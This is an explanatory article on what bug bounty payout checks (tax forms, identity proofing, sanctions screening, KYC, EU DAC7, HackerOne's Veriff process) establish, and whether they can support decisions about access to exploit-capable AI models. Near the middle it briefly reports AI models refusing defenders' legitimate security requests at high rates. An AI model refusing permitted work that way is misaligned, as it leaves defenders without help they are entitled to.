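# Bug bounty payout and tax identity checks as evidence for AI access decisions

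## What bug bounty platforms check before they pay, and why it matters for AI access

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay for valid reports of security flaws in its software. The people who report flaws, called hunters, are independent of the organization and often live in another country. Companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run platforms where hunters can report flaws to many organizations and collect the money. Before a platform pays, it carries out a payout check. It asks the hunter for a tax form, an identity document, and an account to pay into, and it compares the hunter's details with sanctions lists.

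Platforms run these checks mainly because of tax and financial law, but in 2026 the checks gained a second possible use. AI developers now offer models that can write working attacks on software, and OpenAI and Anthropic check the identity of people who want to use those models with fewer restrictions. Many bug bounty hunters want that access, and the bounty platforms have already seen their documents. Whether a passed payout check should count in deciding who gets access depends on what it establishes about a person, which is less than the word "vetted" suggests.

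### From report to payment

Suppose a hunter named Lena Novak, who works under the handle "tidepool", looks for flaws in an online shop. The shop's program policy sets out which systems she may test and how. Such limits can be narrow. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, for example, allow testing only on in-scope sites that the hunter knows GitHub operates, because third parties run some of the sites under its domain name. Lena finds that the shop's password-reset page lets her take over another customer's account. She writes up the steps in a report and submits it through the platform.

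Staff then triage the report, which means they confirm that the flaw is real and rate its severity. CISA (2024), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes a scale from P1 to P5 on the platform it offers to federal agencies, with higher payouts for critical flaws than for moderate ones. Many reports earn nothing, and according to HackerOne's *Payment Preferences*, only useful and valid reports earn a reward. Once a program awards one, the hunter gets an email invitation to claim it.

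The shop then pays Lena through the platform. Under terms in force since May 2026, HackerOne (2026) acts as her agent, so the shop's debt to her ends when it pays HackerOne. HackerOne typically pays her within ten business days of receiving both the shop's money and all the information the law requires from her. The terms allow pseudonyms, so she can remain "tidepool" in public, but HackerOne has to learn who she is. If she refuses to cooperate, HackerOne may give her reward to a charity it chooses, and the shop still keeps her report.

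A check at the point of payment therefore comes after Lena has found the flaw and learned how to use it. It keeps the payer compliant with tax and sanctions law but does little to protect the shop from her. In 2026 HackerOne and Bugcrowd began requiring hunters to pass the identity part of the check before submitting reports to most paid programs. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* distinguishes this new requirement from the older one for payment, which exists because of financial rules. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* gives the purpose of the new requirement as reducing high volumes of low-quality submissions, so the requirement was not mainly a defense against criminals either.

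A vulnerability disclosure program also accepts reports of flaws but usually pays nothing for them. A 2020 directive requires US federal civilian agencies to have one, and Security Magazine explained that each agency could choose whether to add a bounty. The directive also made agencies promise to treat good-faith research under their policies as authorized, TechTarget reported. Some agencies added bounties. The Department of Homeland Security ran one, Hack DHS, in three phases between December 2021 and February 2023. More than 500 researchers took part, and one found a flaw that could have let attackers send official messages from the department's email addresses.

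Disclosure programs don't pay for reports, so a payout check would serve no purpose. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, these programs are open to the public without any identity document. Someone can therefore build a long record of good reports without ever showing a passport, and a search for skilled people among those who have passed a payout check will miss that person.

### The four parts of a payout check

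Platforms differ in the details, but a payout check has four parts:

- The tax form asks for the hunter's legal name, address and, where one applies, tax number, so that the platform can report its payments after the end of the year.
- Identity verification asks for a government document, and usually a selfie, to establish that the document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it.
- Sanctions screening compares the hunter's name and location with government lists of people and places that the platform may not pay.
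- The payment method asks for somewhere to send the money, such as a bank account, a PayPal account or a cryptocurrency wallet.

The checks are stronger together when the names have to match. HackerOne's *Tax Forms* requires the same name on the tax form and the identity check, and does not let a hunter change the holder of the form later. HackerOne also wants that name on the bank account and bans the use of anyone else's account. An impostor would need an identity document, a tax record and a bank account all in the same name. A cryptocurrency wallet has no name on it, so hunters paid that way are identified only by the document and the tax form.

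A background check, which searches criminal and other records, is not one of the four. CISA lists two separate services, access to background-checked researchers and help with verifying identification. HackerOne also separates its criminal background check from its identity check.

### The three steps of identity proofing

Identity verification is the part of a payout check that resembles what AI developers ask for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes identity guidelines that specify what such a check can establish. It released the current version in July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 comments (NIST, 2025). The guidelines are written for federal agencies, and private organizations such as bounty platforms may follow them but are not required to.

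The volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* on enrolling new users (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) defines identity proofing as linking someone using an online service to a real-life person "to some degree of assurance". It divides the process into three steps, which for Lena would go as follows.

In identity resolution, the service collects enough information to distinguish Lena Novak from everyone else it serves. Other people may share her name, but her date of birth, address and passport number together identify only her.

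In validation, the service checks the passport for forgery or tampering, confirms that it hasn't expired, and compares its details with the issuer's records or with another source that draws on them. It must also check death records, because fraudsters can use dead people's documents. The service then has good reason to think that the passport is real and that a Lena Novak with these details exists, but not yet that she is the person holding the phone.

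Verification closes that gap. The service can compare her face with the passport portrait, with a liveness check to test that the selfie comes from a live person and not from a photo, a mask or a generated video. It can also verify her without using her face, by sending a code to an address it has validated or by making a tiny payment to her bank account and asking her for the amount. The standard forbids verification by personal questions, whose answers a thief may have bought along with the rest of her data.

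How much confidence an identity check provides depends on its identity assurance level, or IAL. NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. A mobile phone account can count as fair. Strong evidence must include a facial image or other biometric and come from an issuer under regular public oversight. Superior evidence also includes data that the issuer has cryptographically signed, such as the data on a modern passport's chip.

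| Level | Evidence | Setting | Attacks the level should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One item, fair or better | Remote or on site, with or without staff; automated face matching optional | Automated mass enrollment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong item, or two strong, or one superior | Remote or on site, with or without staff; stricter proof that the applicant owns the evidence | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents, basic social engineering |
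| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | On site, with a trained agent in the room or on video at a controlled kiosk; the service keeps a biometric sample | Advanced forgery and theft, more advanced social engineering, later denial by the applicant |

Under these rules, a passport is superior evidence and is enough for IAL2 if the service reads its chip and checks the signature. If the service has only a photograph of the page, the passport counts as strong evidence at best, and IAL2 requires a second item. The common combination of a passport photo and a selfie therefore meets the evidence rule only for IAL1, which under the standard gives "some assurance" that the applicant is the person claimed. Even IAL1 requires the service to check outside records, so inspecting the document alone is not enough.

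### Six questions inside the word "vetted"

CISA offers agencies "highly skilled researchers, vetted through a background check process". This wording is common in the industry, but "vetted" can mean several things. Someone who calls a researcher named Lena Novak vetted may mean that Lena Novak is a real person, that she is the person at the keyboard, that a company may lawfully pay her, that someone could find her if something went wrong, that she is skilled, or that she will use a powerful tool lawfully.

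NIST designed identity proofing to answer the first two questions. Resolution and validation check whether Lena exists, and verification checks whether she is the one applying. The answers hold only for the moment of the check. If Lena later gives a friend her password, the platform's record will still be in her name, and only login security and the rule against sharing accounts will be left to stop the friend from using the account.

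Whether a company may pay a bug bounty hunter depends on sanctions lists and the hunter's location. Identity proofing supplies the name for screening, but the result can change even when the hunter's identity and skills do not. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, HackerOne paused payments to hunters in Russia and Belarus but kept accepting their reports.

Identity proofing supports traceability, the ability to find the real person behind an account later, but doesn't guarantee it. Temoshok and colleagues give accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing how much water a dam releases, as one reason for proofing. Bugcrowd similarly wants every submission to be attributable to a responsible individual. Proofing produces a record of a name, a document type and an address that worked at the time. To find Lena two years later, an investigator also needs the platform to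 have kept that record, but services following the standard are supposed to delete personal information after an account closes, on a schedule they set. She may also have moved, or live where the investigator's courts have no jurisdiction.

Unlike a passport, a paid bounty is some evidence of skill, because an organization judged the report to be worth money. But HackerOne lets a hunter add up to ten collaborators to a report and split the reward with them, so a payout may not reflect the hunter's own skill. Skill is also an awkward basis for granting access, because a skilled attacker would get more out of an attack-writing model than an unskilled attacker would.

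Identity proofing provides no evidence of lawful use, which is what an AI developer most wants to know about. Temoshok and colleagues put decisions about a person's suitability for a service outside the scope of their guidelines. A deeper difficulty is that whether an attack is lawful depends largely on whose system it touches and whether the owner agreed. If Lena runs the same code against the shop that invited her and against its competitor, she commits a crime only in the second case. OpenAI therefore limits its security access to systems that users own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. That condition applies to each use, so no check at enrollment can show that Lena will keep to it.

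### Why AI developers want to know who is asking

An exploit is a working attack built on a software flaw, and an exploit-capable model can produce one from a description of the flaw or from the code itself. Developers restrict such models because the wording of a request rarely shows its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and may intend either to repair the software or to attack it. Refusing all such requests would also block defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were running into high refusal rates by the summer. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* recounts that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos models to a small group of organizations so that defenders had time to find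 and fix flaws before others got similar tools.

Access decisions matter because approved users can get a model that completes far more advanced security requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test of such requests, its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved users, completed 95.0%.

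If the request doesn't settle whether to grant access, the next step is to check who is making it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the company as shifting from limiting what models do to checking who uses them. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI lists "strong KYC and identity verification" among its objective criteria and expects to automate the process. KYC, short for "know your customer", is the set of identity and risk checks that financial firms must make. Comparing a document check to KYC somewhat overstates what the check covers. Helton points out in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that attaching a real identity to an account is only the first of three pillars of KYC at a bank.

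Bug bounty hunters who have already been through a payout check seem like a convenient group to start with when granting AI access. Their work is security testing, so they are among the people hurt when AI models refuse security requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists bug bounty hunters as eligible to apply. Anthropic asks them for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, which a paid hunter will often have already shown to a platform. The platform may also have a tax form, bank details and a history of accepted reports, which a passport does not provide. Using that record would spare the hunter and the AI company a second check.

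Bug bounty platforms base their checks on the harm a wrong payment can do, which is a lost bounty and perhaps a penalty. An impostor with access to a model that can develop exploits could do more harm by attacking many systems. Anthropic requires more than an individual's identity document for the riskier work. It reserves exploit development for organizations, which must attest, among other things, that they run background checks.

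## Tax forms, sanctions lists and payment providers

When a US company pays Lena Novak for a report, tax law requires the company to record the payment and sometimes to withhold part of it as tax. A bounty platform therefore asks for a tax form before it pays. Which form Lena fills in depends on whether she is a US person, which for an individual means a citizen or resident of the United States. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, can check the form for US persons against its own records, but it usually doesn't see the form for everyone else.

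### Form W-9, for a US hunter

Suppose first that Lena is a US citizen. On Form W-9 she enters her name, address, tax classification (for most hunters, an individual or sole proprietor) and taxpayer identification number (TIN), which for an individual is generally a Social Security number. She signs under penalties of perjury that the number is correct, that she is a US person, and that the IRS has not made her subject to backup withholding for failing to report interest and dividends.

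The IRS's *Instructions for the Requester of Form W-9* (2024) allow a payer, such as a bug bounty platform, to rely on a properly completed and signed form without seeing an identity document. A payer that collects forms online must make "reasonably certain" that the person submitting the form is the person named on it, but the instructions don't require a passport or a selfie for this.

The IRS can check after the end of the year, when the platform files an information return listing what it paid Lena. Payments for services go on Form 1099-NEC, and prizes and awards go on Form 1099-MISC. For payments made in 2026, the IRS's *10 or more returns* gives a reporting threshold of $2,000, up from $600 for earlier years. According to an April 2026 document in the Federal Register, Congress raised the threshold in 2025, and it will rise with inflation from 2027. A hunter who earns $1,500 from one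 platform in 2026 will normally not appear on any return, although for the same earnings in 2025 the platform would have reported her name and number to the IRS. The higher threshold means less paperwork for platforms and fewer government checks on small earners.

The threshold would be even higher for a platform that counted as a third-party settlement organization, a category meant for marketplaces that settle payments between buyers and sellers. Draft instructions that the IRS posted in January 2026 put it at more than $20,000 and more than 200 transactions in a year. A hunter who lives on a dozen large bounties a year would have too few transactions to meet it.

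A platform can also check the number earlier, using the IRS's free, optional matching service. The service compares a name and number with the combination in the IRS database, according to the IRS's *Taxpayer identification number (TIN) matching tools*. A payer can type in up to 25 pairs at a time and get an immediate answer, or upload as many as 100,000 and wait up to a day. Only payers who file information returns, and their authorized agents, may use it, according to the IRS's *Taxpayer Identification Number (TIN) Matching*.

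A match shows that the name and Social Security number belong together, but not that Lena typed them, because the service doesn't check a face or a document. Anyone who bought her name and number from a data thief would get the same result.

### What happens when the number is wrong

If Lena leaves the number out, or enters one that doesn't have nine digits, the platform must immediately start backup withholding, sending 24% of each reportable payment to the IRS. She can claim that money as a credit on her tax return. Writing "applied for" in the box doesn't prevent this, because the 60-day grace period for people awaiting a number covers interest and dividends but not pay for services.

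A number that looks right but belongs to someone else takes longer to detect. According to the IRS's *Backup withholding “B” program*, the IRS compares the information return with its records and sends the platform a notice listing the mismatches. The platform checks for typing errors of its own, then sends Lena a letter with a new W-9. If she signs and returns it, withholding stops. She has to produce a document only if her name appears in a second notice within three years. For a Social Security number, that document is a copy of her Social Security card.

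A person using a false tax number could therefore collect a bounty in January 2026, appear on a return filed in early 2027, and answer the first notice with another signed form. For someone deciding on access to an AI model, a clean tax record in the first year means only that no mismatch has been reported yet.

A Treasury regulation, republished on CustomsMobile as *Taxpayer Identification Number (TIN) matching program*, also forbids payers to consider match results when deciding whether to open or close an account. An "account" includes any relationship in which the payer is likely to make reportable payments, such as a platform's relationship with a paid hunter. The platform may refuse an account to someone who won't provide a number, but not because the matching service returned a mismatch.

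A second, stricter regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Confidentiality of information*, allows information obtained under the backup withholding law to be used only to comply with that law or for purposes that a separate section of the tax code permits. Violations can lead to civil damages. Telling an AI developer that Lena's number matched would have nothing to do with withholding, so the rule appears to forbid it. The tax number is the only item in a US hunter's payout check that a government compares with its own records, but it is also the item platforms are least free to share.

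### Form W-8BEN, for a hunter outside the United States

Now suppose Lena is a Slovenian citizen living in Ljubljana. She fills in Form W-8BEN, whose main purpose is to establish that she is not a US person. Several of its lines apply only in special cases, which the IRS's *Instructions for Form W-8BEN* (2021) set out.

| Line | What Lena enters | When the IRS requires it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Name, country of citizenship, permanent address | Always; a post office box is not acceptable as the permanent address |
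| 4 | Mailing address | If it differs from the permanent address |
| 5 | US taxpayer number | For certain treaty claims and for income from US partnerships, among other cases |
| 6a | Foreign taxpayer number | If she holds a financial account at a US office of a financial institution and receives reportable US income; she may also use it to support a treaty claim |
| 8 | Date of birth | If she holds a financial account at a US office of a financial institution |
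| 9–10 | Treaty country and the terms she relies on | If she claims a lower tax rate under a treaty |
| Part III | Signature and date | Always |

A financial account is something like a bank deposit or an investment account. A hunter waiting for a bounty doesn't have one with the platform, so the IRS doesn't require her foreign taxpayer number or date of birth on that ground. She would generally need a US or foreign taxpayer number to claim a treaty rate, but she has little reason to claim that rate because the United States generally taxes nonresidents only on US income. The IRS's *Nonresident aliens* assigns pay for personal services to the place where the person did the work, so if Lena found the flaw at her desk in Ljubljana, her bounty is foreign income. The same would be true if the bounty counted as an achievement award, because *Source of income* treats awards to nonresidents for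 activities abroad as foreign income even when the payer is American.

The answer changes if she found the flaw while visiting Las Vegas for a conference. Her pay would then be US income, normally taxed at 30%, and she would need a different form to claim an exemption. The platform probably wouldn't know where she had worked unless she told it.

The IRS's 2022 instructions for payers who collect W-8 forms tell the platform to review the form for completeness and accuracy. It may then rely on the form unless it knows, or has reason to know, that something on it is wrong. A contradiction in the platform's own records gives it reason to know. For example, if Lena had shown a US passport during identity verification, the platform could no longer accept her claim to be foreign and would have to get a new form or other documentation. Without such a contradiction, tax law doesn't require an identity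 document from her.

No government routinely checks the form either. Lena gives it to the platform, and under the instructions, the platform should keep it and not send it to the IRS. A valid W-8BEN also exempts the platform from reporting her on a Form 1099, so her name doesn't reach the IRS that way. The matching service can't check a Slovenian tax number, because the number isn't in the IRS records it searches. Penalties for a false statement are a weaker deterrent to someone US authorities would struggle to find.

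The address on a W-8BEN is of limited use for tracing a hunter because it may be out of date. The form generally stays valid until the end of the third calendar year after the year the hunter signs it, so one signed in March 2026 lasts until December 31, 2029. A hunter must report a change that makes the form incorrect within 30 days, but the IRS generally doesn't count a move within or between foreign countries unless the hunter has claimed treaty benefits. Lena could move from Ljubljana to Buenos Aires and leave a valid form with her old address on file for years.

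If a researcher provides no form, the platform must use presumption rules to decide whether to treat her as American or foreign. Depending on the result and the type of income, it may have to withhold 24% or 30% of the payment. If it fails to withhold when it should, it can owe the tax itself, plus interest and penalties. Tax law therefore handles missing forms mainly through withholding, and a platform that refuses to pay anyone without a form is stricter than these rules require.

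### Sanctions screening

Sanctions law can forbid a payment. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers US sanctions and publishes lists of people and organizations. US companies need a license to deal with anyone on the main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. Other sanctions cover nearly all dealings with a territory, such as North Korea. These rules bind every US company, so an American bounty platform must comply with them itself and can't leave that to its bank. European platforms have a similar duty under the EU's own lists.

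OFAC doesn't prescribe a screening method. It encourages companies to match their precautions to their risks, but civil liability is strict, so a company can owe a penalty for paying a listed person even if it didn't know who the person was. A platform that pays thousands of strangers abroad has good reason to screen all of them, and to screen them again as the lists change.

Screening software has to check aliases as well as names, and it has to allow for different spellings, because the same Arabic or Russian name can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. OFAC's public search tool, for example, scores names by similarity of spelling and sound. A lower cutoff score catches more variants but also flags more innocent people. The platform separately checks whether the hunter is in a sanctioned territory. It may take the hunter's location from an address, an identity document, a bank's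 country or an internet connection.

False matches are common because very few people are on the lists and many people share their names. Suppose a platform has 50,000 payees, five of whom are on a list. If the software flags all five and 1% of everyone else, staff will have about 505 alerts to review, and about 500 of them will concern the wrong person. A hunter with a common name may have to wait for her money several times, while someone with a rare name never notices the check.

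In its guidance on name matches, OFAC tells companies to resolve an alert by comparing the rest of the entry, which may include a date and place of birth, nationality, passport number and past addresses. If only one of several names matches, such as the surname, the match is not valid. Identity verification helps an honest hunter here because her passport supplies the birth date that clears her, which is missing from a W-8BEN with the optional lines left blank. If the match is real and the sanctions require blocking, the platform must freeze the money rather than cancel the payment, and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

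A clear result on a sanctions check means that the details the hunter provided didn't match a list on the day they were compared. If she provided someone else's details, the result describes that other person. A clear result also gives almost no information about conduct, because OFAC lists people to serve foreign policy and national security, and most people who break into computers, including many convicted of it, have never been on a sanctions list. OFAC has listed some people for cyberattacks, however, so a confirmed match to one of those entries would matter a great deal to an AI developer.

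A location match is also weak evidence of conduct. When HackerOne paused payments to Russia and Belarus in 2022, it cut off bug hunters there regardless of how they had behaved.

### Who has a legal duty to do KYC

The legal duty to do KYC falls on financial institutions, though platforms and hunters often use "KYC" to mean the whole payout check. In the United States, this duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, which cover banks, securities brokers and money transmitters, among others. A bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from each person who opens an account. It must verify enough of this information to reasonably believe it knows who the customer is, and monitor accounts for suspicious transactions.

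A bounty platform accepts money from one party and passes it to another, which is the basic definition of money transmission, but two exemptions may apply. The first covers a company that moves money only as an integral part of providing some other service. A platform can argue that its service is running bug bounty programs, with triage and reporting tools, and that paying hunters is a necessary part of it.

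The second exemption covers payment processors that help a buyer pay for goods or services. The processor must have an agreement with the seller and must use a settlement system that admits only regulated financial institutions. HackerOne's terms fit the first condition well because they make HackerOne the agent of the hunter, who sells the service. Bank transfers can meet the second condition, but cryptocurrency payouts can't, because anyone can use a public blockchain. A platform that pays in cryptocurrency would have to rely on the first exemption.

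A typical US bounty platform therefore probably has tax and sanctions duties of its own but no federal duty to do KYC. This depends on each platform's contracts and payment routes, and US states have separate licensing laws for money transmission. EU payment law has a comparable exclusion for commercial agents who act for only the payer or only the payee. A platform without a KYC duty may still promise its bank or payment provider, by contract, that it will identify the people it pays. The two companies then decide how thorough the check is, and the Bank Secrecy Act's standard for banks doesn't govern it directly.

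An institution with a duty to identify customers checks its own customers. When a platform sends Lena a bank transfer, the platform is the sending bank's customer and Lena is the receiving bank's customer. Her bank identified her when she opened the account, perhaps ten years ago in a branch. If she chooses PayPal, PayPal has to identify her. If she chooses cryptocurrency, an exchange that holds her wallet will usually have identified her, but no institution has to identify her if she keeps the wallet on her own computer.

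None of these institutions sends its file on Lena to the platform, which sees only whether the payment arrived. A successful payment may not confirm her name, because US commercial law lets a receiving bank credit a transfer by account number alone, as long as it doesn't know that the name and number refer to different people. Even if the platform requires the account to be in the hunter's own name, there may be nobody checking. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer and warn the payer if they don't match. A platform that pays Lena in euros from a bank there can therefore learn whether the account is in her name.

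### What DAC7 adds in the European Union

Council Directive (EU) 2021/514, usually called DAC7, has required online platforms since January 2023 to tell EU tax authorities what their sellers earn. For an individual, the platform must collect the full name, main address, date of birth, any VAT number, and the taxpayer number from each EU country that issued one, or the place of birth if there is no taxpayer number. By the end of each January, it reports these details, the seller's earnings for each quarter of the previous year and, if it has them, the details of the account it paid into.

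The directive requires more information than a W-8BEN does. Its small-seller exemption applies only to people who sell goods, so if the directive covers bug hunting at all, it would cover a hunter who earned a single €100 bounty.

DAC7 defines a personal service as time-based or task-based work that an individual carries out at a user's request. Bug hunting is clearly task-based, but it is less clear that anyone requests it. A company with a public program never asks Lena in particular to test anything, and it pays only if she finds something, so the bounty could be described as a prize for a result. However, the company publishes a policy listing the systems it wants tested and the prices it will pay, and hunters work in response to that policy through software that connects the two sides. On balance, a bounty platform probably falls under DAC7. The case is stronger for private programs,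 where a company invites chosen hunters, and for penetration tests that a platform arranges for a fee.

The duty can also apply to platforms outside the EU. A US platform that connects EU-resident sellers with customers must register in one member state and report there, unless the US already exchanges equivalent information. Lena's Slovenian residence could make an American platform subject to the directive, although EU authorities will find it easier to enforce the rule against a company in Paris or Antwerp.

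Platforms must check sellers' details against their own records and any free electronic tool that a member state or the EU provides to validate tax or VAT numbers. They need to ask for an identity document or a certificate of tax residence only if a tax authority gives them reason to think the details are wrong. If a seller has not answered the first request after two reminders and at least 60 days, the platform must either close the account or withhold payments until the seller answers.

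Lena's W-8BEN stays with the platform, but a DAC7 report goes to the Slovenian tax office, which already has her on record and can compare the report with her tax return. The office would probably catch an invented name or number. A real person's stolen details might pass until the office asked that person about bounties she never earned.

The table below sets out what each duty establishes about a hunter and who, if anyone, confirms it.

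| Duty | Fact it establishes | Confirmation from outside the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Collect Form W-9 | Someone claimed this name, number and US status under penalties of perjury | None at the time of signing |
| Report payments to the IRS, with optional number matching beforehand | The name and taxpayer number belong together | Yes, by the IRS, if payments reach the threshold or the platform uses the matching service |
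| Collect Form W-8BEN | Someone claimed this name, citizenship, address and foreign status | Usually none |
| Backup withholding | No fact about identity; it secures tax when a number is missing or wrong | The IRS identifies wrong numbers; a second notice within three years requires a document |
| Comply with sanctions | The name and location provided didn't match a list on that date | Governments write the lists, but nobody outside confirms the hunter's details |
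| KYC by the hunter's bank or payment provider | The account holder passed that institution's check, perhaps years ago | Yes, by the institution, but the platform doesn't see the file and may not learn the account holder's name |
| Report under DAC7, where it applies | The platform paid a seller with this name, birth date and tax number | An EU tax authority can compare the details with its records after the end of the year |

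## HackerOne's identity check

HackerOne requires more of hunters than US tax and sanctions law does, because it pays only those who have passed an identity check. Since August 2026, hunters have also had to pass this check before submitting a report to any bug bounty program. Those who pass get a green badge on their profile, which means the account holder passed a document check within about the past year. Because hunters now need the check before they can submit a report, the badge no longer means that they have ever found a flaw.

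### The procedure, from rules to payment

Suppose Lena Novak opens an account today as "tidepool" and signs the rules of engagement on the identity page of her profile. These appear to be the *Clear Rules of Engagement*, a contract written for HackerOne Clear, a more selective tier of hunters. A HackerOne data sheet lists signing it as a step for everyone who gets verified. Lena promises to keep customers' information confidential and agrees to background investigations, including searches of criminal records, although the ordinary identity check doesn't include a criminal records search. The contract is also out of date. It names Berbix and First Advantage as the companies that run the checks, while the current help pages name Veriff for identity and Checkr for criminal records.

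Lena then consents to Veriff processing her data, and HackerOne redirects her to Veriff's site. She needs her document in hand because the session closes after about five minutes. HackerOne tells her to photograph the photo page of a passport, or both sides of an identity card, driver's license or residence permit. Veriff accepts only the physical document, not a photocopy, screenshot or digital ID. Lena must also turn off any VPN and use an ordinary phone or computer, not an emulator or a jailbroken device. A VPN hides her location, and an emulator can make it easier to feed the software a prepared image instead of live camera footage.

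HackerOne is less clear about whether Veriff always checks Lena's face. It tells hunters to take a selfie "if requested", but on a page for customer organizations it describes the selfie as a standard part of the check, in which the hunter photographs the document and then herself in real time, and Veriff compares the two. Without a selfie, Veriff could validate the passport but not confirm that it is Lena's, and her badge would look the same as if she had taken one.

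The instructions call for a clear photograph of the passport's machine-readable zone (the lines of coded text at the bottom of the photo page) and contain nothing about reading the chip. If Veriff doesn't read the chip, a passport alone supports only IAL1, the lowest of NIST's identity assurance levels.

When the session ends, Veriff confirms on screen that it has collected the data. HackerOne then emails the decision, usually within 72 hours. According to the data sheet, HackerOne also consults OFAC for every hunter it verifies, wherever the hunter lives. Lena may therefore go through sanctions screening before she earns anything.

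Next, HackerOne asks Lena whether she is a US person and whether she is filing as an individual or a business, then has her fill in and sign the tax form that fits her answers. Staff aim to review it within 72 business hours, but may take longer if her details differ from those on an earlier form. HackerOne won't pay her a monetary award until she has submitted a valid tax form, passed the identity check and selected a payment method.

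### The rules that tie the steps together

A person could pass each step with someone else's help, so HackerOne has rules meant to ensure that the same person completes every step. The table lists each rule with an abuse it makes harder.

| Rule | Abuse it makes harder |
|---|---|
| The identity check must be in the name of the tax form holder | Combining one person's passport with another person's tax details |
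| The tax form holder can never change | Selling an established profile, with its reputation, to someone else |
| Only one profile per person can be verified | Starting again under a new handle after a ban or a run of bad reports |
| No payments to third parties | Collecting money for someone who couldn't pass the check |
| Identity verification expires after 12 months | Using an account long after its verified owner has given it away |
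| Tax forms must be renewed every three years | Leaving old details on file indefinitely |

The yearly renewal matters most to anyone who wants to rely on the result later. HackerOne warns Lena a month before her verification expires. If she misses the deadline, she loses the badge and can't submit to bug bounty programs until she renews. HackerOne can also ask her to verify again at any time. But if Lena sold her account the day after passing, the buyer could use it for up to a year before needing her document again.

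Anyone who submits a forged document, or has another person or a paid service complete the identity check, faces a permanent ban from HackerOne. Its terms also forbid hunters from sharing or selling accounts and make the account holder responsible for everything done through the account.

With a business account, the person whose identity was verified may not be the person doing the work. Under HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*, a company that does security research has one account and one profile, and the owner who signed up is responsible for all activity on it. An employee could find and report a flaw, and the reputation would go to the shared profile. According to HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions*, a hunter who sets up a company only to receive her own rewards still counts as an individual. HackerOne doesn't explain in its tax or identity instructions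 how the name on her passport should match the company's name on the tax form.

Under its July 2026 privacy policy, HackerOne generally keeps vetting and payment data for seven years after its relationship with a hunter ends, which is long enough to be useful for traceability (HackerOne, 2026). The vetting data can include a date of birth, nationality, current and previous addresses, a tax number, images of the identity document and measurements from a face scan. An investigator with a legal right to the file could expect to find it two years after Lena's last report.

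### The login account and the "natural person"

HackerOne stores a hunter's tax form and payments in a separate record from the login account that holds their reports and reputation. It explained this in a February 2019 post-mortem, *A small set of users were assigned someone else's payout preference* (jobert, 2019), published as report 498845. HackerOne had found that it had attached the wrong payment details to some accounts.

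At the time, HackerOne's main platform and its payments system each had a record called a "User". In the main platform, a User was anyone who could sign in. In the payments system, a User was a "natural person" with a tax form, payout preferences, past payouts and OFAC check results. Each system numbered its Users separately, and the main platform stored a link from each login to the matching payments record.

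Until April 2016 the two numbers were the same, because every sign-up created a record in both systems. HackerOne then launched a public API, a way for other software to connect to the platform, and began creating some accounts that couldn't receive bounties. Those accounts had no payments record, so the two numbers no longer matched for hunters who signed up later. For example, if both systems had reached 5,000 and ten such accounts were then created, the next hunter would be number 5,011 in the main platform and number 5,001 in the payments system.

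In December 2016, HackerOne set up a way to pay its employees' bounties through payroll. Engineers took a list of employees' ID numbers from the main platform and used it to change records in the payments system. For employees who had joined since April, the numbers matched other people's records there. Twelve outsiders ended up with a HackerOne employee's payout preference and couldn't change it. If any of them had earned a bounty, the money would have gone to the employee.

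HackerOne noticed the error more than two years later, on February 19, 2019, and fixed it the next day. None of the twelve had received a bounty, so no money was misdirected. The engineers had run the change by hand on the live system, which bypassed the company's mandatory code review. HackerOne has since improved the connection between the two systems and now notifies users when their default payout preference changes.

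HackerOne rated this small incident as low severity, but it affects what a payout check can establish. Even if Veriff is right about Lena's passport and the IRS is right about her tax number, HackerOne could still attach both to the wrong handle. HackerOne's identification of "tidepool" as Lena Novak depends on the reference between the two records as well as on the documents.

The post-mortem also lists what a payments record held in 2019. The list includes tax forms and OFAC checks but not identity documents, though it ends in "etc." and may be incomplete. Even so, a HackerOne payment from 2018 doesn't by itself show that anyone compared the hunter's face with a passport.

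### Identity checks before the first report

Before August 2026, HackerOne offered its standard identity check only to hunters who had submitted a valid report, according to an older help page. Lena could have submitted her first report as "tidepool", waited for triage, and shown her passport only if she wanted to be paid. Now she has to show it before she submits that report.

Cyber Security News reported that HackerOne made the change to reduce low-quality submissions, to get valid reports to programs and through validation faster, and to keep hunters' reputations attached to their verified identities. The news site had first attributed the new rule to regulations on reward payments, but it published a correction after HackerOne clarified the point.

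The pressure came from a rise in reports made with AI tools. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of this rise on HackerOne to February 2026, when reports across the industry more than doubled. Some were valuable, but others were duplicates or made claims that nobody could verify. Programs that cover open-source code were hit especially hard, because many people ran AI scanners on the same code and reported the same flaws.

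An identity check can make accounts harder to replace, though it doesn't measure the quality of reports. Previously, a hunter who had ruined her reputation with bad reports could open another account fairly easily, although this breached the terms. Now that HackerOne verifies only one profile per person, she would need someone else's document to verify a new account, and someone running automated tools through fifty accounts would need documents from fifty people. The check is much less effective against someone who uses an AI scanner with a single verified account, because she can still submit poor reports until HackerOne or a program stops her.

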